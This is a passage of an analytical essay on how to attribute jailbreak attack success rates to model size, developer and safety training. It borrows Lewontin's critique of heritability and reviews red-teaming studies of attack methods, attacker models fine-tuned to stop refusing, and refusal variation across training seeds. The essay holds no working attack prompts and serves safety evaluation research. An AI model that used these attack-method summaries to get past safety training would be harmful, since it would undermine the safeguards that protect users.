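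Shares can also show which factor would help to predict a new model's ASR, if the analyst checks the predictions on models left out of the fit. In the example with developers A, B and C, both factors predict left-out models less accurately than they fit all six. Predicting a left-out model's ASR from the developer's other model gives an error of 10 points, compared with 5 in the full fit. For the line fitted to size, the typical error rises from 12.6 to 16.1 points, slightly worse than the 15.9 points from guessing the average of the other five models. Developer still predicts ASR better than size does, but its share of the variance in left-out models is about 60% instead of 86%, and size's share is slightly negative.

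Report #164 would often fail this check before it began, because leaving out a developer's only model leaves no developer mean to predict from.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of capabilities, treats size more carefully. It analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by scores on tests such as reasoning and knowledge, and linked about 40% of the variance to model size and about 9% to the contributor who submitted the model. This order is the reverse of Failure First's, but *AI Cartography* measured ability, not resistance to attack, and many contributors submitted altered versions of the same few base models.

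Their regression has an average slope for size and lets the slope differ between groups of results, defined by architecture, benchmark, contributor and type of deployment. They then ask how consistent the slope is:

slope reliability = (average slope)² / [(average slope)² + variance of the slopes between groups].

The reliability is 0.53 for the raw benchmark scores, which implies that the standard deviation of the groups' slopes is 94% of the average slope. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about one in seven groups has a slope with the opposite sign to the average. For an estimate of the general ability underlying all the benchmarks, the reliability is 0.97, and the standard deviation is only about 18% of the average slope. A single share of variance for size would not show this difference.

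Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the contributor's share as a causal effect, because the label covers differences in training, documentation and where a model came from. They also tested several statistical descriptions of the benchmarks on held-out data. The one that scored best on a conventional measure of fit predicted held-out answers less accurately than a simpler one, scoring 0.77 against 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

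Altered versions of the same base model also complicate such checks, because an analyst who leaves out one model may still have several near copies of it in the data. To test how well size or developer predicts the ASR of a genuinely new model, the analyst would have to leave out all versions of a base model together.

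## The norm-of-reaction argument from genetics

Geneticists divide the variation in a trait between genes and environment, much as Report #164 divides the variation in attack success rates (ASRs) between developer and model size. In the 1970s, critics of this practice concluded that one can learn very little from the resulting shares about what genes or environments do, because the effect of a gene can depend on the environment. The same objection applies to jailbreak tests if the effect of a model's size depends on its safety training.

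### Heritability and the dispute over IQ

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance, in a given population, associated with genetic differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* distinguishes a broad version, which counts all the genetic variance, from a narrow one, which counts only the part that comes from the additive effects of gene variants. Breeders use the narrow version to predict the results of selection. If they select parent plants that are 10 cm taller than average and heritability is 0.4, the next generation should be about 4 cm taller than that average.

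Researchers can't run breeding experiments on people, so they usually compare twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary. Researchers assume that both kinds of twins have equally similar home environments, so they attribute any extra similarity between identical twins to genes. They calculate heritability by subtracting the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and doubling the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correlation in height is 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 80%.

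In 1969, the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen claimed that the difference in average IQ between Black and white Americans was largely genetic. He inferred this from high estimates of heritability among people of European ancestry (Shen and Feldman, 2022, *Diversity and its causes*). The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in 1970 with examples from plants. Two inbred populations might each have no genetic variation, so that heritability is zero in both, while the difference between them is entirely genetic. Or heritability might be 100% in both, while the difference between them comes entirely from the environment. Jensen's inference was therefore invalid even if the heritability estimates were correct.

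### Lewontin's argument

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) attacks the method itself, not just Jensen's claims. It first explains that it is a mistake to treat heritability as a measure of how much a trait can be changed. A trait could have a heritability of 100% and still change completely after a simple change in the environment.

*The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) gives the example of phenylketonuria, a disease in which the amino acid phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain. People get it if they have a rare mutation and eat phenylalanine. Nearly everybody eats phenylalanine, so the mutation accounts for who gets the disease, yet a diet low in phenylalanine largely prevents the damage. By contrast, all humans have a defective gene for making vitamin C, and the few whose diets lack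 the vitamin get scurvy. Scurvy therefore has a heritability of zero, even though the mutation is one of its causes.

If two bricklayers build a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin points out, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. It is just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. Likewise, if the effect of size depends on safety training, we cannot say how many points of a single model's 20% attack success rate come from each.

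Researchers usually get round this by explaining how individuals differ from the average, instead of explaining the trait of any one individual. Lewontin writes the standard linear model as

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e.

Y is an individual's trait and μ is the population mean. G is the mean for everyone with the same genotype, and E is the mean for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, which is the part of the average deviation from μ for a particular genotype in a particular environment that G − μ and E − μ don't account for, and e is the rest. For jailbreak tests, we can let G be the mean ASR of models with the same safety training and E the mean ASR of models of the same size.

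Every term in this equation is in units of the trait. If E − μ is small, the environment may hardly have varied, or it may have varied a lot without affecting these organisms. The equation balances by definition in both cases, so an analyst can't tell them apart without measuring the environment itself.

The averages also depend on the population, because G is an average over its common environments and E is an average over its common genotypes. If the mix of genotypes or environments changes, the averages and variances change, even if each genotype responds to each environment as before. Lewontin therefore calls the analysis local, meaning that its result holds for one population at one time.

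Answering a causal question requires the norm of reaction, the curve that shows how one genotype's trait changes across environments. In one of Lewontin's diagrams, two genotypes both score higher as the temperature rises, but one starts lower and climbs faster, so the curves cross in the middle. The variance shares depend on how common each temperature is, even though the curves stay the same. If all temperatures are equally common, the genotypes have the same mean, so genotype's share of the variance is zero. If most individuals live at the cooler temperatures, the genotype with the flatter curve nearly always scores higher, so genotype's share is large and the interaction's is small.

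Jensen had described the genetic variance as the variation that would remain if the environment were constant. Lewontin shows that this can be badly wrong. Suppose two genotypes differ little at the usual temperatures but a lot at a high one. Keeping every individual at the high temperature removes the environmental variation but can increase the total variance. To predict the effect of such a change, we need to know how each genotype responds to temperature, the current mix of genotypes and environments, and which environment everyone will get.

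Real curves do cross. Lewontin plots data that the geneticists Dobzhansky and Spassky published in 1944 on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. Each line represents flies with two identical copies of one chromosome from a natural population. A few genotypes survived badly at every temperature, probably because of a single harmful gene. Most responded to temperature, some much more than others, and their lines crossed. Shen and Feldman report that Lewontin and Anand Gupta, a doctoral student, later found a similar result in experiments on the number of bristles on the flies' abdomens.

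Lewontin grants one exception, the additive case, in which the curves are parallel. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the analysis of variance can recover it whatever the mix of genotypes and environments. But the shares of variance still depend on the mix. Suppose the larger of two model sizes always lowers ASR by 10 points and heavier safety training always lowers it by 5. If all four combinations are equally common, size accounts for 80% of the variance and training for 20%. If 90% of the models are large, with training still split evenly within each size, the shares are 59% and 41%.

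Researchers often assume additivity because it is simple or seems a reasonable first approximation. Lewontin replies that simplicity is not evidence, and that a first approximation is good only near the present average. A small interaction in one population doesn't justify the assumption either, since the interaction may be much larger over a wider range. Lewontin also saw "not a scintilla of evidence" for Jensen's hypothetical IQ curves, which never crossed and spread further apart in richer environments.

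### Four kinds of model

An invented example shows how this could happen with jailbreaks. It has two model sizes and two amounts of safety training, and each of the four combinations has a fixed attack success rate (ASR).

| | Light training | Heavy training | Effect of heavier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Large model | 60% | 10% | −50 points |
| Effect of larger size | +20 points | −25 points | |

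These numbers are plausible if safety training decides whether a larger model uses its greater ability to answer disguised requests or to refuse them.

If the sample contains equal numbers of each kind, the overall mean is 36.25%. The means for light and heavy training are 50% and 22.5%, each 13.75 points from the overall mean, so training contributes 13.75², or 189.1, to the variance. The means for small and large models are 37.5% and 35%, each 1.25 points away, so scale contributes 1.6. The total variance is 317.2, and the interaction between training and scale contributes the remaining 126.6. Training therefore accounts for 59.6% of the variance, scale for 0.5% and the interaction for 39.9%.

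Training's share is 121 times as large as scale's, about twice the ratio of 57.5 in Report #164. Yet a company that enlarged a lightly trained model, on the grounds that scale doesn't matter, would raise the model's ASR from 40% to 60%. Scale's share is small because the rise of 20 points and the fall of 25 points nearly cancel in the averages.

The shares depend heavily on which models are common, although the ASRs in the four cells never change:

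| Sample | Training | Scale | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds equally common | 59.6% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| 90% heavily trained, sizes balanced | 31.1% | 48.0% | 20.8% |
| 90% large, training balanced | 91.8% | 0.1% | 8.1% |
| 90% small, training balanced | 32.8% | 0.8% | 66.3% |

When 90% of the models have heavy training, scale has a larger share than training. This change is realistic because the whole industry might adopt heavier safety training within a few years. An analyst who tested models before and after the change could conclude first that only training matters and later that scale matters more, even though scale and training had worked in the same way throughout.

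The sample with mostly large models illustrates Lewontin's warning against ignoring small interactions. Heavier training lowers ASR by 50 points for large models and by only 5 for small ones, even though the interaction accounts for just 8.1% of the variance.

Making all the models the same size could raise or lower the variance, depending on the size chosen. With equal numbers of each kind, the variance is 317. If all the models were large, their ASRs would be 60% and 10%, and the variance would almost double, to 625. If they were all small, it would fall to about 6. We might have expected a fall of 0.5% in either case.

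Measuring ASR in log-odds wouldn't solve the problem. Changing units can sometimes make curves parallel when they differ only in steepness. But in this example, a larger model has a higher ASR than a smaller one after light training and a lower ASR after heavy training, and any units that keep ASRs in the same order will preserve that reversal.

### Size curves from three developers

Failure First published ASRs by model size for three developers in Report #164, and they look somewhat like crossing norms of reaction.

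| Developer | Smallest listed | Middle | Largest listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 billion: 51.7% | 120 billion: 40.7% | 200 billion: 15.3% |
| Mistral | 7 billion: 0% | – | 123 billion: 29.5% |
| Nvidia | 9 billion: 39.8% | 12 billion: 35.9% | 30 billion: 40.8% |

Extra safety training may explain the fall in ASR at OpenAI. Failure First suggests that ASR rises at Mistral because the larger model is better at understanding attack prompts and complying with them. Nvidia's curve is roughly level, perhaps because all three model sizes received about the same training. If the explanation for Mistral is right, greater ability raises ASR when safety training is weak, as in the lightly trained column of the invented example.

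These curves are only suggestive, because each is based on two or three models. Mistral's 0% comes from 21 prompts, so the true ASR could be as high as about 15%. The table also seems to leave out at least one Mistral model. Mistral's 234 graded responses average 3.1 points below the fitted line. If they all came from the two models in the table, with 21 from the small one, the average would be nearly 4 points above the line, so the sample probably includes another Mistral model with a fairly low ASR.

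Nvidia's curve depends on how we count parameters. Its 30-billion-parameter model is probably Nemotron 3 Nano, which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. If we counted only active parameters, it would be the smallest of the three models, and ASR would fall slightly with size instead of staying level.

OpenAI's curve has the clearest slope but compares very different products. The smallest model is GPT-4o mini, whose size is a guess, and the middle one is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from a later generation. In Report #179, Failure First also lists GPT-4.1 mini, which has the same estimated size as GPT-4o mini but an ASR of 0%. The 51.7-point gap between the two mini models is larger than the whole fall along OpenAI's curve. Newer models don't always do better, either. The project records two Google models at 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ASR of 0% while a preview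 of the newer Gemini 3 Flash had 12.3%. Different prompts or grading may account for some of these gaps.

To measure a true norm of reaction, we would hold training fixed and vary size. The closest the project comes is a series of models with the same architecture, ranging from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, that had been modified to remove their refusals. Larger models in the series were safer (rank correlation −0.949, p = 0.051), but this is one curve from very few models. Without a matching curve for models with their refusals intact, we can't tell whether the effect of size depends on training.

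### Replies to Lewontin

Lewontin ended by urging geneticists to stop looking for better ways to estimate "useless quantities". Most philosophers of biology accept much of his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consensus that heritability estimates are misleading about the genetic causes of human traits, and lists Elliott Sober and Robert Northcott among those who defended or refined Lewontin's criticism. But some objections to it are good, and "useless" was probably too strong.

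In *Heritability and Causality*, Sesardic argues that critics greatly exaggerate the difficulties caused by interaction and by the dependence on one population. The size of interactions is partly an empirical question, and Lewontin's diagrams show only that they could be large. Sesardic adds that if the objections succeed, they may damage environmental explanations even more. Similarly, in Report #164, if interaction means we can't infer from the 65.3% figure that safety training matters, we also can't infer from the 1.1% figure that scale doesn't. This weakens the claim about scale more, because the claim about training has separate evidence, such as the Llama models that lost their refusals after other people fine-tuned them.

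Another reply is that a local causal question can be legitimate. Suppose a regulator wants to know what would happen to the present population of models if every lightly trained one received heavy training. With equal numbers of the four kinds, the average ASR would fall from 36.25% to 22.5%. If 90% already had heavy training, it would fall only from 25.25% to 22.5%. Both predictions require local information that a full set of curves alone wouldn't provide. However, they use the difference between the means for light and heavy training, not training's share of the variance. They also assume that the analyst has accounted for everything else that differs between lightly and heavily trained models.

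The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat gives heritability a causal interpretation along these lines. On this view, the locality problem is largely one of stability, because the relation between gene and trait may not hold when background conditions change. The same seems true of jailbreaks. If the analyst had measured the right factors and separated their effects, a variance share could summarise causes in this year's models and still be a poor guide to next year's.

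Effects are also sometimes additive, at least roughly. In the Norwegian safety scores, the Borealis models led the Gemma 3 models by 7.0 points at 12 billion parameters and 6.0 at 27 billion, so an analyst could treat the effects of family and size as nearly additive over that range. But the approximation fails for smaller models, where the lead was 0.8 points at 1 billion parameters and 14.2 at 4 billion.

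The dispute is partly about what "interaction" means. *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research* (Crews, Weisberg and Sarkar, 2015) contrasts Fisher's idea of interaction as a component of the variance with that of the biologist Lancelot Hogben, who saw it as part of how an organism with a particular genotype develops in a particular environment. In the four-cell example, Fisher's interaction falls from 39.9% to 8.1% of the variance when most of the models are large. Hogben's doesn't change, because safety training works ten times as well on a large model as on a small one in both samples.

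The philosopher James Tabery takes a view close to Lewontin's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points to a long-term study of antisocial behaviour in which genes and environment interacted. But many other reported interactions between a single gene and the environment have failed to replicate, so we can't assume that such interactions are always large.

Sauce and Matzel defend the study of variation by distinguishing the causes of an outcome from the causes of variation in it. Every fire needs oxygen, fuel and something to ignite it, and it makes no sense to ask which matters most in one fire. But a city official who wants fewer fires can ask why some buildings burn and others don't, and the answer may be old wiring or portable heaters. Oxygen can't explain the difference, because every building has it. Similarly, a survey of ASRs could suggest where to look for the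 causes of differences between models, even if it can't measure the effect of each cause.

The sociologist Jeremy Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees with most of Lewontin's argument but objects to calling the estimates useless. He argues that they meaningfully describe particular populations, and that many high estimates together helped persuade social scientists to take genes seriously. Variance shares for jailbreaks could similarly persuade companies to investigate why some developers' models are so much easier to attack. This is a much weaker use of variance shares than Report #164 makes.

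### Counterfactual heritability

Two recent papers define a variance share in causal terms from the start. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, compare an individual with an imaginary non-identical twin, who has genes drawn at random from the same population but lives in exactly the same environment. Write Y for the individual's trait and Y′ for the twin's. The counterfactual heritability is

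ξ = Var(Y − Y′) / [2 × Var(Y)].

The measure is 0 if changing the genes never changes the trait, and 1 if the twins' traits are uncorrelated even though they share an environment. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, extend the idea to any number of factors and call the result counterfactual explainability.

To calculate it for scale in the four-cell example, we pick a model at random and redraw its size while keeping its training the same. Half the time the size stays the same, and so does the ASR. Otherwise the ASR changes by 20 points after light training or by 25 after heavy training. The average squared change is ½ × (400 + 625)/2 = 256.25. We divide this by 634.4, which is twice the total variance, and get 40.4%. For training, the possible changes are 5 and 50 points, the average squared change is ½ × (25 + 2,500)/2 = 631.25, and the share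 is 99.5%.

| | Ordinary share | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 59.6% | 99.5% |
| Scale | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Interaction | 39.9% | in both of the above |
| Sum | 100% | 139.9% |

The counterfactual shares add up to more than 100% because each one includes the whole interaction. This is reasonable, since changing either factor also changes the effect of the interaction. Training still has the larger share, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 121.

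Gao and Zhao give a more extreme case, in which two factors are each equally likely to be −1 or 1 and the outcome is their product. Neither factor alone is associated with the outcome, so both ordinary shares are zero. But changing either factor always reverses the outcome, and both counterfactual shares are 100%.

The difference can also be large for yes-or-no traits. In one of Lei and colleagues' examples, an individual has a trait if the sum of genetic and environmental effects is above zero. The trait's ordinary broad heritability is 30%, but its counterfactual heritability is 85%. A single answer to a jailbreak prompt is also a yes-or-no outcome, so an ordinary variance share calculated from individual answers could understate how often a change in size or training would change the answer.

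The counterfactual share has some of the same drawbacks as the ordinary one. It depends on the population, which Lei and colleagues consider appropriate for a concept in population genetics. If 90% of the models have heavy training, scale's share rises to 68.9% and training's falls to 52.0%. A developer also couldn't tell from a share of 40.4% that a larger size raises ASR after light training and lowers it after heavy training, and would still need the four cells to see this.

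The calculation also needs strong assumptions. Size and training must be independent of each other and of anything else that affects ASR, as they would be if assigned at random. A weaker version requires this only among models that share certain background factors, but the analyst then has to know and measure those factors. Each model's ASR must also not depend on the size or training of other models. This assumption could fail when a company trains a small model on a larger one's answers, because changing the larger model's safety training might then change the small model's ASR.

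Even with random assignment, nobody can observe the same model at two sizes in otherwise identical circumstances, so data on different models usually give a range for the counterfactual share instead of one number. Suppose we know the sizes and ASRs in the four-cell example but not the training. Small models have ASRs of 35% and 40%, and large models have 10% and 60%. If enlarging a model kept the ASRs in the same order, 35% would become 10% and 40% would become 60%, and scale's share would be 40.4%. If it reversed the order, 35% would become 60% and 40% would become 10%, and the share would be 60.1%. The share must therefore be between these values. The ASRs of large models are much more spread out, so an analyst could discover that scale matters without measuring training.

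Gao and Zhao get a single estimate by assuming that the order stays the same. For scale, this gives the correct answer, 40.4%. For training, when size is unknown, it gives 60.1% instead of 99.5%, because the curves cross and heavier training reverses the order of the small and large models. Measuring both factors makes the assumption unnecessary in this example.

Report #164 didn't measure training, and it has too few models of each size to compare the spread of ASRs across sizes. If size were independent of everything else that affects ASR, and there were no sampling error, scale's counterfactual share could be anywhere from the published 1.1% to 100%.

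### Where the analogy fails

Companies choose a model's size and safety training together, so the two are unlikely to be independent. Genetics has a version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of basketball, where tall children are more likely to get coaching, so an analysis may attribute the effect of coaching to genes for height. Lewontin describes a worse case, in which "economic success" appears heritable because employers discriminate by skin colour.

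The shares can be very misleading when size and training are associated. Suppose 45% of the models in the four-cell example are small with light training, 45% are large with heavy training, and the other two kinds make up 5% each. Scale on its own now accounts for 56.9% of the variance, compared with 0.5% when all four kinds are equally common, and training on its own accounts for 82.5%. Most of this is overlap, because nearly all the large models also have heavy training.

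Gao and Zhao handle such cases by requiring a diagram of which factors cause which. They argue that if one video is an unauthorised copy of another, the original should get all the credit for the content, even though the two are identical. Likewise, if a company decides on safety training because of a model's size, size should get some of the credit for the training's effects. If the company decides on both because of its budget, the credit should go to the budget. Geneticists have an advantage here because parents pass on their genes before the child has an environment of its own, whereas an AI company may decide on a model's size and its safety training at the same time.

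Commercial models also lack a natural population. A geneticist can at least try to sample the people who live in a country, but a tester has to choose which models to attack. New releases can change the mix of models within months, whereas human gene frequencies usually take many generations to change much.

In other ways, language models are much easier to study than people. Lewontin thought norms of reaction for complex human traits were impossible to measure, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Crews and colleagues explain that these curves are easiest to draw for organisms that reproduce asexually. Richard Woltereck drew the first ones for water fleas, whose clones can be raised on different amounts of food. Similarly, a developer can copy a pre-trained model exactly, give each copy different safety training, and attack them all with the same prompts.

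Copying a model doesn't help a researcher vary its size, because a larger model normally needs its own pre-training. The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same safety training at two sizes. They could give both models the same 10,000 examples of refusals, or train each until it refuses equally often on a practice set, and these choices could produce different curves.

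## Experiments on scale, safety training and repeated training runs

Researchers who themselves set a model's size or training can avoid much of the confounding in surveys of commercial models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) crosses three model sizes with four safety interventions, a larger version of the grid in the four-cell example.

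### Model size and type of safety intervention

The models had 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The plain models had no safety intervention and were given only one example conversation to make them behave like assistants. The prompted models were given 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With rejection sampling, a prompted model wrote 16 answers, and a separate scoring model selected the two it rated least harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trained the model itself to write answers that the scoring model rates highly.

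Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from these models in conversation. They assigned the workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had, so strong attackers could end up with one kind of model only by chance. Report #164 had no such protection against uneven prompts.

According to the scoring model, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. That would be an interaction, because size would help only after one kind of training. But the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings show no clear trend with size for any type of model.

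Neither measure is fully convincing. RLHF trains a model to get high marks from a scoring model, so a larger RLHF model may just be better at getting high marks. The crowdworkers' ratings are subjective, and when other people re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The grid also doesn't fully separate scale from training, because Ganguli and colleagues matched the size of the scoring model to the size of the model it trained. The largest RLHF model therefore learned from the largest scoring model. It may have been safer because it could learn more from the same training, or because the larger scoring model trained it better.

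### Size with and without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of sizes. Its ten models from the Pythia family ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which is more than ten doublings, and its Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the results come from classifiers, which are models that choose a label instead of writing an answer. The six tasks included detecting spam, deciding whether a film review is positive, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. An attack added a short string of text to the input, and succeeded if the model then mislabelled something it had labelled correctly before.

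Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. For film reviews, the median attack success rate (ASR) was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% against the largest. For spam, ASR was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

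The only results from chat models are for harmful questions put to the released Qwen2.5 models. The attack success rate fell steadily as model size increased. Howe and colleagues counted only questions that a model refused before the attack. The smallest model refused about 56% of them and the largest 98%, so the small models were probably tested on questions that were easier to refuse, which makes the trend more impressive. Howe and colleagues think the larger models gained more from their safety training, but Qwen's developers chose that training and may not have given every size the same amount.

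Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it on the attacks. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds lowered it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given ASR, so Howe and colleagues call them more sample-efficient. They still needed more computation overall, because each round takes more computation for a larger model.

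The largest Pythia model may have needed fewer rounds partly because its training attacks strengthened faster. It trained for 5 rounds and the smallest model for 60, and the attacks grew stronger over each model's own schedule. By the fifth round, the largest model was training on attacks with 64 steps of optimisation, while the smallest was training on attacks with about 13.

Another part of the larger models' advantage is a head start. Where they began with lower attack success rates (ASRs), they kept their lead during adversarial training but didn't widen it. A model that starts ahead reaches any target sooner, even if it gains no more from each round. Models of all sizes improved at roughly similar rates when measured in log-odds, so these results are not good evidence that size changes the effect of training.

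The results differ when the test attack isn't the one used in training. If the string appeared slightly before the end of the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. If it appeared at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Training on weak, random strings helped small models more than large ones against a strong attack, reducing the small models' ASR from above 95% to below 75%. So we can't summarise the interaction between size and training with one number, even for a simple classifier. Howe and colleagues did not adversarially train any chat models, so we can only guess whether jailbreaks behave the same way.

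### The choice of attack

The more recent *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used chat models but varied training and size separately. It compared successive stages of post-training in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 4B with and without extra safety training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps for each attack. One attack optimises a string of text using the model's internal calculations, one has another language model rewrite the request, and one applies ready-made disguises.

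| Model | Optimised string | Rewriting | Disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
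| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters lowers the attack success rate of optimised strings by 26 points, but that of rewriting by only 2 points. A tester's conclusion about whether size matters would therefore depend on which attack they used.

The effect of training depends on the attack too. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B 23 points more resistant to rewriting but 31 points less resistant to optimised strings. In Tulu 3, the later training stages raised ASR under all three attacks, by a total of 40 points for disguises, with no change in size or developer. A safer model has therefore not necessarily had more training, because later post-training can undo some of the effect of earlier safety examples.

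Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured the computation needed to reach an attack success rate of 50%. Attacks with optimised strings needed 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. This overstates the gain in robustness, because the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes more computation.

The experiment varies size in some model families and training stage in others, so it can't show how the two interact. Each row is also a single trained model. The researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds, but the seeds changed the attack, not the training.

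### The attacker's capability

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the attacking model. They fine-tuned 22 language models to stop them refusing to help with attacks, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs using 29 target models. For each pair, they took the highest attack success rate (ASR) among four attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test across many subjects, rather than by parameter count.

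Success depended on the gap between the two models. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line

log-odds of ASR = k × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) + b,

and the median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. An attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. We can use the line to see what happens when a target's score rises from 30% to 60%, as it might in a larger model:

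| Attacker's score | ASR, target at 30% | ASR, target at 60% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 5% | −26 points |
| 60% | 80% | 31% | −49 points |
| 90% | 99% | 91% | −8 points |

The more capable target divides the odds of success by 8.7 in every row, so attacker and target do not interact in log-odds, though they interact strongly in percentage points. A tester would see little benefit from a more capable target if the attackers were very capable, or so weak that nearly everything failed. The last row is an extrapolation, because the strongest attackers in the study scored about 62%. Panfilov and colleagues extrapolate similarly for human attackers, who they assume would score 89.8%. If that figure is about right, it could help explain why the two public competitions found only a modest link between capability and robustness.

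The attackers are the experimental part of this study. The targets are models as companies released them, each with its own safety training, so their capability may be confounded with that training, as size may be in Report #164. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their capability. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that unusually strict safety training is the reason. Later Llama models did not have this advantage.

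Capability has an R-squared of 0.83 across the targets, but only after leaving out the four models where safety training seems to have mattered most.

### Twins among language models

Most of the experiments above used one training run for each combination of model size and training. Training starts from random numbers and takes examples in a random order, so repeating the same recipe produces a different model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much these models differ.

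Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on different data recipes. A data recipe is a choice of text sources and of how to filter and mix them. For each of 25 recipes, DataDecide includes three models with 1 billion parameters, which differ only in the random seed for pretraining. The researchers gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models, all with the same size and safety training.

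Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, giving about 9.6 million responses across all models. An automatic judge classified each response as a refusal or not. The outcome measure is the non-refusal rate, which is broader than attack success rate (ASR) because a model can fail to refuse without producing anything harmful.

To see whether two models have the same weaknesses, Chang and colleagues correlated their non-refusal rates across the prompts. Even two identical models would fall slightly short of a correlation of 1, because each rate is estimated from only 20 responses. They corrected for this by dividing the correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. In one typical pair, the reliabilities were about 0.95 and the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

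The comparison works like a twin study. Two models that share a pretraining run correspond to identical twins, because they differ only in the order of their post-training examples.

| Pair of models | Same data recipe | Same pretraining run | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | yes | yes | 0.984 |
| Same recipe | yes | no | 0.811 |
| Different recipes | no | no | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173 (95% interval 0.167 to 0.179). Changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032 (0.024 to 0.043). The averages are in the same order in all 25 recipes. Which jailbreaks work on one of these models therefore depends much more on random variation between pretraining runs than on its training data.

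Even 0.779 is a high correlation, partly because some requests are easy to refuse and some disguises work on nearly every model. Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each disguise and each request on 1,212 prompts that combined 91 disguises with 300 requests. The correlations were then 0.946 for twins, 0.421 for models with the same recipe and 0.365 for models with different recipes. People also labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models, and twins were again more alike than models from separate runs, by 0.156, with a wide interval from 0.036 to 0.294.

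Sharing a seed does not explain why twins are alike. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same data in the same order. After safety training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the figure for twins. Runs with the same seed can diverge because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the small rounding differences grow during training. So a developer who retrained a model with the same data, code and seed would still not get the same weaknesses.

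### What the 49%, 32% and 19% mean

How often a model fails to refuse is a separate question from which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' overall non-refusal rates into 49% for data recipe, 32% for pretraining run and 19% for post-training seed. The corresponding standard deviations are 3.5, 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Squaring them gives variances of about 12.3, 7.3 and 4.4, or roughly 51%, 30% and 18% of the total. The published shares differ slightly because they are corrected for the judge's errors.

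This is a much better variance partition than Report #164's. Each recipe has the same number of models, so the shares don't overlap, and the method subtracts the variation that luck would produce. The researchers chose the seeds and gave every recipe the same treatment. Even so, the shares are very uncertain, and they change with the judge and the prompts:

| Measure | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
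|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, main judge | 49% (12% to 70%) | 32% (16% to 59%) | 19% (11% to 37%) |
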